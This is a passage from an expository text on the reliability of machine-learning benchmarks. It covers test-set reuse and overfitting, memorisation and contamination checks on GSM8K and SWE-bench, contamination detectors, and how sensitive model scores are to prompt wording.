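If η is 1 point and R is 20%, a submission with a 19.4% error rate gets the answer 20%, so the team can't tell whether it was slightly better than the previous best or much worse. A submission at 18.7% gets the answer 19%. With a suitable step size, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), even if every submission depends on the earlier answers. This guarantee covers only the best result so far, which is enough for a leaderboard.

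A second version of the Ladder calculates its own margin, which is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the current best, divided by √n. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest through it, and the rankings barely changed. There was little overfitting in that contest, so the replay shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the random-label attack, which produced a rapidly growing bias on an ordinary leaderboard but only a small one on the Ladder.

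The Ladder is weaker against participants with several accounts, since each account gets its own answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams in one company that share their results would cause the same problem.

### Evidence from real benchmarks

The rebuilt ImageNet test set described earlier had a companion for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10 is cheap to train on, so researchers had probably tuned even more models against its test set. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images from the same larger collection and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The new scores followed a simple pattern:

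new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

The best model's score fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The models ranked almost the same on both test sets. As with ImageNet, this is good evidence that adaptation to the test set had not been growing over the years. It is weaker evidence against a constant amount of adaptation, because inflating every model's score equally would shift the line relating the two sets of scores without changing its slope.

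Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set into a public and a private part and mixes the items together. Entrants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. If the division is random, the two parts come from the same source, so public scores that are systematically higher than private ones suggest that entrants adapted their models to the public part.

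Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little or no adaptive overfitting in most of them. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had very small test sets or didn't split the public and private items randomly. One had only 400 public and 100 private items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

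Kaggle's rules may have contributed to this result. The site limits how often a team can submit, and the private score decides the prize, so entrants have a reason not to tune their models to the public score. A company team with unlimited test runs and no private test set may overfit more.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of deliberately choosing versions by their test scores. The researchers used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a set of artificial signals called MNIST-1D, and the language tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They tested eight types of model on each benchmark, with 30 repetitions per type. In each repetition, they split the data afresh, trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed, and picked one version by its validation score and one by its test score. In total,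 they trained 36,000 models. The inflation in the table is the difference in test accuracy between the two picks, averaged over the 30 repetitions. The last two columns count how many of the eight models overtook another when the researchers tuned only that model on the test set, and when they tuned all eight on it.

| Benchmark | Test items (approx.) | Inflation across model types (points) | Overtaking, one model test-tuned | Overtaking, all test-tuned |
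|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the scores of all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 35 of them the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. The advantage disappeared on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, where models tuned on test data averaged 86.12% and those tuned on validation data averaged 86.16%.

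The size of the effect broadly fits the earlier calculation. Choosing among thirty equally good versions with independent errors would inflate the score by about 4 points on RTE and half a point on CIFAR-10. The measured values were lower, as expected if versions share errors and differ in quality.

When the researchers tuned every model on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Three benchmarks kept the same order throughout, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Those pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the variation between runs.

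These results apply to a mild form of reuse. Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, without looking at earlier scores, so they tested only the slower rate of growth. They acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. The largest model had 142 million parameters, and most comparisons involved only 30 versions, so the results could differ for a long series of changes to a modern language model.

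### Why the effect is usually small

One explanation is that models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. By the formula for correlated errors, this much similarity would reduce the inflation from selection by roughly a third. The size of the test set also matters. The researchers calculated that, even ignoring similarity, about 257,000 models chosen in advance could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with a 95% chance that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

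Having many classes also makes overfitting harder. With two classes, a random guess is right half the time, and a slightly high score gives useful information about many labels. Most guesses are wrong when there are 1,000 classes, so a score reveals little about the right labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of scores an attacker needs to inflate the result by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores, and it needed a good existing model to narrow down the likely labels. On a two-class test of the same size, the random-label attack would gain about 7 points.

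This can't be the whole explanation, since some of the Kaggle competitions had only two classes, such as dogs and cats. Blum and Hardt suggested another reason. A researcher who checks only whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Several of these explanations may apply at once.

Hardt has also argued that benchmarks preserve the ranking of models better than their absolute scores. The evidence here supports this view. On the rebuilt image sets, scores fell by several points but the ranking barely changed, and in the 2026 study, tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts. A reused test set is therefore more reliable for choosing between two versions than for telling a customer how well the chosen version scores.

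### When reuse is dangerous

The risk is greatest with small test sets. If a team compares ten agents on 100 tasks, and every agent has a true success rate of 80%, the best score will on average be about 6 points too high. A test set with many items can also be smaller than it looks. The 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people, and the number of people is a better guide to how much that test could show about new people. For competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say that a reliable general recommendation needs broader research.

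Rankings also become unreliable when developers tune some models on the test set more than others. In the 2026 study, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival when they alone were tuned on the test set, compared with 2 when all the models were. This can easily happen when a team spends months adjusting its own system on a benchmark, then compares it with a competitor's model that it ran once with default settings. The fairest remedy is to tune both on separate validation data. If that is impossible, giving both the same number of attempts on the test set makes the comparison more even, but the scores will still be too high.

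### Keeping a sealed set

A team that wants an absolute score others can rely on needs held-out cases that played no part in its choices. Kaggle's private items are a useful model, but entrants can see the inputs, though not the labels. A stricter set hides both. The team should set the cases aside before development starts and give them to someone outside the project, who runs the finished system and returns only an overall result, because a list of failed items would show developers exactly what to fix.

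The person who keeps the test set should log every use of it, with the date, the version tested, the result and any decision that followed. The log should include tests of abandoned versions, intermediate checkpoints and prompt changes, as well as runs by automated systems, which can test thousands of candidates overnight.

Developers can use the log to calculate how far the results still hold. For a sealed set of 2,000 items, the table shows the margins given by the formula for versions fixed in advance. These margins are worst-case guarantees that hold with 95% probability, and the actual errors will usually be much smaller.

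| Use of the sealed set | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| One version, tested once | ±3.0 points |
| Ten versions, all fixed in advance | ±3.9 points |
| Ten versions, each designed after a pass or fail for the earlier ones | ±5.2 points |
| Ten versions, each designed after exact scores for the earlier ones | ±13.4 points |

The third row uses Dwork and colleagues' "description length" argument. If each answer is only pass or fail, the team can arrive at no more than 1,023 different versions over the ten rounds, so the formula applies as if the team had fixed all 1,023 in advance. An exact score on 2,000 items has 2,001 possible values, which allows far more versions. Returning only pass or fail is therefore an easy way to make a sealed set last longer.

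The team should also decide in advance how many times it will use the sealed set and what score the system must reach. If the team changes the system because of a result on that set, those cases become validation data. The team can still use them to compare versions, but it will need new cases for its next independent estimate.

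## Testing with new and altered questions

A sealed test set helps only if the team set it aside in time. The questions and answers of a public benchmark may already be in a model's training data. Testers can change the questions so that a memorized answer no longer helps. If the model's score stays about the same, memorization probably contributed little to it. If the score falls, the model may have memorized the original answers, or the new questions may be harder.

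### Three ways to change the questions

Testers can write new questions that match an old benchmark in style and difficulty, turn old questions into templates and fill in new names and numbers, or edit a detail so that the correct answer changes.

Here is an invented template for an arithmetic problem:

[Name] packs [x] [fruit] equally into [y] boxes and gives away [z] of the boxes. How many [fruit] are left?

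answer = x − z × (x ÷ y)

| Version | Name and fruit | x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya, apples | 48 | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| New 1 | Tom, plums | 63 | 7 | 3 | 36 |
| New 2 | Aisha, pears | 40 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| New 3 | Leo, lemons | 72 | 9 | 4 | 40 |

A model that has memorized the answer "32" gets all three new versions wrong. The template must also require that the number of boxes divides the number of fruit, which excludes 50 plums in 6 boxes, and that z is smaller than y. A careful tester would also exclude 64 plums in 4 boxes with 2 given away, because the answer is again 32.

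Some edits change the answer but leave the problem about as hard as before. For example, changing "gives away 2 of the boxes" to "keeps 2 of the boxes" makes the answer 16. Other edits change the difficulty too. One problem in *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 set of arithmetic templates, asks for the price of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. If the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it is $18. If a model fails only the longer versions, the added difficulty may be the reason.

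Templates are easy to reuse, but they cover only the kinds of problems already in the benchmark. A model that has learned the procedure for each template will pass, even if it can't solve other problems at the same level. New questions test a wider range, but they take more work to write and are harder to match to the old ones.

### Arithmetic tests in 2024

Two projects in 2024 applied these methods to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. They called the set GSM1k and initially kept it private.

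The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model scoring near 80%, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points between sets of this size. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised the questions.

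A model that has memorised old problems can still solve new ones. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept only its largest model free of contamination, so they suggested that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

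In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They checked that each template reproduced the original answer, reviewed ten versions of each by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. The original scores were close to the average for sets that changed only the names, but not for sets that changed the numbers. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer is still correct when only the names change. Slightly harder arithmetic in the new sets would produce it too, although the researchers kept the numbers in similar ranges. The 21 results are also not fully independent, because all the models faced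 the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the average version, every model would have appeared to overfit.

Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. With only 100 questions per set, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show an average gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets by chance alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. It does show that these models didn't solve every version of a problem reliably, but it is weak evidence for their broader hypothesis that language models of the time could not reason logically, especially as GPT-4o's average score barely fell.

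Later projects have extended the method. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) takes it into other languages, and *LPDS* (2026) also uses templates for finance and engineering.

### Checking whether the new questions are harder

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues point out in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (2024) that altered questions can be harder or easier than the originals. Harder questions exaggerate the effect of contamination, and easier ones can hide it. Zhang and colleagues made several checks for such differences in difficulty.

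The researchers matched GSM1k and GSM8K on the estimated number of steps in each solution and on the size of the answers, because models tend to do worse with large numbers. They also showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for identifying the GSM1k problem. People succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing, a difference that chance could explain.

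Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were apparently no harder. With only about 60 solved problems per set, this check could easily miss a difference of a few per cent.

Finally, the researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data were older than GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on both sets. Neither can have memorised the benchmark, so a drop in their scores would have meant that the new problems were harder. However, neither could solve many of the problems in the first place, so their scores had little room to drop.

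The comparison between newer models is more convincing. Some models with similar scores on GSM8K had very different scores on GSM1k, which greater difficulty alone can't easily explain. Testers can use the same idea to correct a result:

excess drop = (old score − new score) for the tested model − (old score − new score) for a comparison model

Suppose the tested model falls from 92% on the old questions to 84% on the new ones, and a model that has never seen the benchmark falls from 90% to 87%. The excess drop is 5 points. The comparison model should have a similar score on the old questions, because harder questions may affect strong and weak models differently.

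Wrong answer keys also lower scores. If the key is wrong for 5% of the new questions, a model that solves 95% of them will score about 90%. Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of their 2,108 draft problems without seeing the intended answer, and discarded those on which the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. Some of the discarded problems may have been sound and the second solver wrong, but a set without this check could contain many ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

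### Results for newer models

More recent results suggest that a model can encounter a benchmark in training without gaining much from it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a test on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card, reports that Anthropic had found most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs in its training data. Anthropic's researchers rewrote 100 items by hand, changing the answers but keeping the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

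Anthropic concluded that memorization was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to its model's CharXiv score. The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one, because with 100 items, chance alone could move the score difference between original and rewritten items by several points, and the rewritten items may have been slightly easier. Anthropic omitted its results on another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of the benchmark's images were in the training data and too few of the questions allowed equivalent rewrites.

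New examinations offer another check on memorization. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended, so memory of the six proof problems can't explain the model's score of 97.6%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Results on six proof problems are weak evidence of ability in other kinds of mathematics.

### Memory in a coding benchmark

The evidence of memorization is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, called an issue, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

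Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only the text of each issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which files needed changing. They repeated the test on issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and on recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks over time. Each cell gives the Claude 3.5 result first, then the Claude 3.7 result.

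| Source of issues | Named all the right files | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65%, 63% | 73%, 71% |
| BeetleBox | 12%, 12% | 43%, 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17%, 19% | 35%, 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12%, 8% | 34%, 30% |

The first column probably exaggerates the difference. On the other datasets, the models often named one right file but not all of them, which suggests that those fixes involved more files. Having more files makes it harder to name them all but easier to name at least one. Even when naming one was enough, the models did 26 to 41 points better on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that they had already learned something about its projects or tasks, but it doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show how much that prior learning helps an agent that can read the code. When the models also had a list of files,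 they named at least one right file about as often on the January SWE-rebench issues as on SWE-bench Verified.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested the effect on complete fixes. Their software gave each project new names for its files, functions and classes, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". It also reordered parts of the code, rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. All four models they tested solved fewer tasks:

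| Model | Original projects | Altered projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

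Unfamiliar names might make any project harder to understand, so Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the changes. This is the right kind of control, because the model can't have memorised these tasks, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

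### What the laboratories did about it

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its researchers had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. They had also audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name that was not in the issue. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on such tasks.

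Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were close to impossible to solve fairly. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks per run on average, so it must have passed at least 51 of those 82. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. Or some of the tasks may have been fairer than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

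According to *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser limits on that probability, and the new model still scored higher than its predecessors at every limit. This supports the claim that the new model was better. It is weaker support for the 93.9% figure, because a model could remember one required name and write the rest of the fix itself, which the check could easily miss.

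OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct fixes and others accepted incomplete ones. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, 16 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified. Because SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks and so many of them are faulty, the difference is almost no help in judging whether the model relied on memory.

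### Paraphrased questions in the training data

Developers often remove training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. This doesn't catch benchmark questions that have been paraphrased or given a new setting or new numbers. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, call training on such variants "variant contamination". They found that it greatly raised models' scores on the original questions, even when the training data contained no exact copies. Template tests can miss the problem, since a model that has trained on many versions of a question may do just as well on another version.

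Many older detectors look for text that a model predicts unusually well. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for predictable text. Paraphrasing weakens this signal because the model was not trained on the exact wording of the test item.

Liang and colleagues' detector, DVD, instead compares many answers to the same question. It rests on the idea that a contaminated question sometimes leads the model to follow a remembered solution and sometimes to wander away from it. The method has three steps:

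1. Sample 50 answers, choosing tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. For each answer, add up the log-probabilities of its 20 least likely tokens and divide by the answer's length. Call the result D.
3. Calculate the variance of D across the 50 answers. A high variance suggests contamination.

If the model follows a remembered solution in a fraction π of its answers, the variance is

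Var(D) = πσ_M² + (1 − π)σ_U² + π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)²

Here μ_M and σ_M are the mean and standard deviation of D for remembered answers, and μ_U and σ_U are those for the other answers. Suppose μ_M is −0.2, μ_U is −0.6, and both standard deviations are 0.05. The variance of D is then 0.0425 if half the answers come from memory, but 0.0025 if none or all of them do. The detector could therefore miss a question that the model has memorised perfectly.

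To test DVD, Liang and colleagues contaminated models by fine-tuning them on variants of questions from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA. The table gives the range of results for four Qwen2.5 models after one pass through the data. The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated question higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

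| Detector | Omni-MATH | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DVD | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Min-K%++ (adjusted probabilities of the least likely tokens) | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| CDD (similarity of repeated answers) | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

DVD did best in every case except the largest model on Omni-MATH, where Min-K%++ was slightly ahead. DVD's advantage was much larger on SuperGPQA. Even so, an AUC of 0.75 is too low for judging individual questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are contaminated and a tester accepts false alarms on 10% of the clean ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would flag about 37 contaminated questions and 90 clean ones.

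DVD also needs 50 answers to every question and access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Liang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to answer length and format, and that testers need to recalibrate it for each kind of task. The formula for D shows why length matters. If the 20 least likely tokens have log-probabilities that add up to −60, D is −0.30 for a 200-token answer and −0.15 for a 400-token answer. A question that attracts both short and long solutions could therefore look contaminated when it isn't.

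Fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than a few paraphrases scattered through a huge pretraining dataset. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) tested several earlier detectors, including CDD and a method related to Min-K%++, on mathematics questions that had entered training data naturally. None reliably separated contaminated questions from clean ones, and combining them helped little. Mathis did not test DVD, so its performance on natural contamination remains uncertain. A high DVD score is a reason to test the model on newly written questions, but a benchmark with a low score may still be contaminated.

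## Asking the same question in different ways

A tester can also keep an old question and change only its wording or format. These changes preserve the question's meaning, so they test directly for brittleness, and they take little effort because a program can alter thousands of questions at once.

Formats also differ in ordinary testing. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, most evaluators write their own software for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They use the same questions and answer options, but the template, the text that tells the model how to respond, can differ. Two published scores for the same model may therefore come from different formats.

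### Changes that should not matter

The table applies six kinds of change to an invented multiple-choice question, "Which planet is closest to the Sun?"

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | Whihc planet is clsoest to the Sun? |
| Spacing | Which pla net is closest tothe Sun? |
| Padding | """""Which planet is closest to the Sun?""""" |
| Added context | You are an experienced astronomer. Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
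| Paraphrase | Which planet orbits nearest to the Sun? |
| Option order | "Mercury" moves from option A to option C |

A tester who changes the option order must also update the answer key and leave out questions with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B". A question with four options has 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put the right answer in each position once. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in any order and picks option A for the rest. If A happens to be right for 40% of those, the model scores 76% in the original order and averages 70% over the four orders.

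### Checking that the meaning survives

Changing a question's wording can accidentally change its correct answer. For example, deleting "to" from "the water rises to 5 metres" turns a final depth into an increase. *Brittlebench* therefore counts a change as semantics-preserving only if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the changes most likely to fail this test, which were typos and deleted, merged or split words. GPT-5 found only five failures, including a split "greater than" and a missing "of" between two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's 94% of the time.

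Altering a question can make it harder to read without changing its answer. The default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, which is more errors than most people make. A team can check for this by giving people both versions under a time limit, much as Zhang and colleagues did with new arithmetic problems. If people also do worse on the altered version, part of the model's drop in performance reflects a harder task.

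Paraphrasing may instead make a question easier, because a language model usually does it and may tidy up the question or use phrasing that other language models handle well. *Brittlebench* suggests this as one possible reason its paraphrases did little harm to most models' performance. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses tighter controls, replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences according to their grammar, so that each new sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one.

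### Results from Brittlebench

The Meta team tested every kind of change in the table except option order, for which it cites earlier work. It did more than 1,800 test runs on eight benchmarks. Six were multiple-choice, including GPQA (the larger set that contains GPQA-Diamond) and MMLU (general knowledge in 57 subjects). The table below gives average results on those six. Each drop is in percentage points and comes from the most harmful change of its kind.

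| Model | Original score | Typos, spacing and deleted words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

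The study's headline figure of about 21% comes from the smallest Llama model. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut its score from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding cut its score from 33.1% to 10.7%, which is below the 20 to 25% that guessing would score on most of these questions. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside a special tag, so the model was probably often failing to give its answer in the required form. That is still a fault, but a developer would fix it differently from a failure to understand the question.

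Word-level changes such as splits had a similar effect on code, cutting Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "i nt" for "int", and the programs no longer ran. A space inside a piece of code arguably changes the task, so this result is weak evidence of how models handle untidy English.

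The two commercial models also lost points, Claude Opus 4.5 most from long runs of extra spaces and GPT-5 most from typos. The effect of typos on GPT-5 differed greatly between benchmarks, giving a 95% interval of 4 to 17 points, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 is more sensitive to such changes than Claude. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its original score was below that of an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its drops may be smaller at the settings most people would choose for difficult questions.

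Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly in Claude Opus 4.5, the one model on which the team tested it. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). This analysis left out questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer, which may partly explain why its drops are smaller than those in the table.

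Changes can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes mattered too, because the second acts on text that the first has already altered. Fifteen single changes make 210 ordered pairs, so a team testing combinations soon has to choose which ones to test.

Evidence is thin on models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which both date from 2025. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 leading models working as agents. The agents often coped well with broken tools but could still fail, or act differently, when the researchers reworded their instructions. A five-day project, *In other words*, reworded alignment tests for leading models and found measurable but inconsistent effects. Rewording probably still affects the best models,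 but these results don't show how much it affects those of late 2026.

### When the ranking changes

Changing the format of a question can affect some models more than others, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. *Brittlebench* reports that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen3-8B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on the original questions but trailed it by 6.5 points after the researchers added quotation marks.

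The 63% figure includes any change of order, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, better shows how large the changes are. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives a correlation of 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, close to a single swap, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. Small wording changes therefore make close comparisons unreliable, and padding such as added line breaks can reorder models that looked clearly different.

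### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

The average drop in score can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail 50 questions it had answered correctly and answer correctly 50 it had failed, its score stays the same even though 100 results have changed. *Brittlebench* measures this by recording whether the model is right (1) or wrong (0) on each question in each wording, then splitting the variance of those results into two parts.

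Let p_i be the share of wordings in which the model gets item i right, and let p̄ be the average of p_i over all items. The variance of a set of zeros and ones is p̄(1 − p̄), or p̄ − p̄². Adding and subtracting the mean of p_i² gives

p̄ − p̄² = [mean of p_i² − p̄²] + [p̄ − mean of p_i²]

The first bracket, the item part, is the variance of p_i between items. It is large when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. The second bracket, the prompt part, equals the mean of p_i(1 − p_i). It is zero if no item's result depends on the wording. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

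Here is an example with four items and four wordings:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | p_i | p_i(1 − p_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The model is right in half of the 16 cells, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.094. The item part is (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5²) ÷ 4 = 0.156. The brittleness score is 0.094 ÷ 0.25 = 0.375.

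In the Meta team's tests, the score was roughly a half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. But a model can have a high score even when few of its answers change with the wording. Suppose one model gets 96 of 100 items right in every wording and the other four right in half the wordings. Its brittleness score is 0.51. A second model gets 50 items always right, 40 always wrong and 10 right in half the wordings. Its score is 0.10, although more than twice as many of its items are sensitive to wording. The first model scores higher because it has so little other variance. It helps to report the variance due to the prompt, or the number of items whose result changes, alongside the score.

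Guessing can also raise the score, because a model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option each time the wording changes. More than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from changes to the prompt, which the researchers attribute to models having nearly mastered both benchmarks. For weaker models on GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. The score also depends on which prompt changes are tested, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

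### Why one run per wording is not enough

The Meta team ran each item once in each wording. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some of the differences between wordings may be due to chance. A common precaution is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

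Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, whatever the wording. With one run in each of four wordings, a typical row would be 1, 0, 0, 1. The measured prompt part for such items would average about 0.19, although the wording has no effect at all. The full split has three parts:

total variance = item difficulty + effect of wording + variation between identical runs

With one run per cell, a tester can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. *Brittlebench* assumes that variation between runs is small and treats its prompt part as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Running each cell a second time would let the tester estimate the run-to-run part and correct for it. If identical runs give different results on 6% of cells, the run-to-run part is half of that, 0.03, because two runs with success probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p),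 which is twice the variance of a single run.

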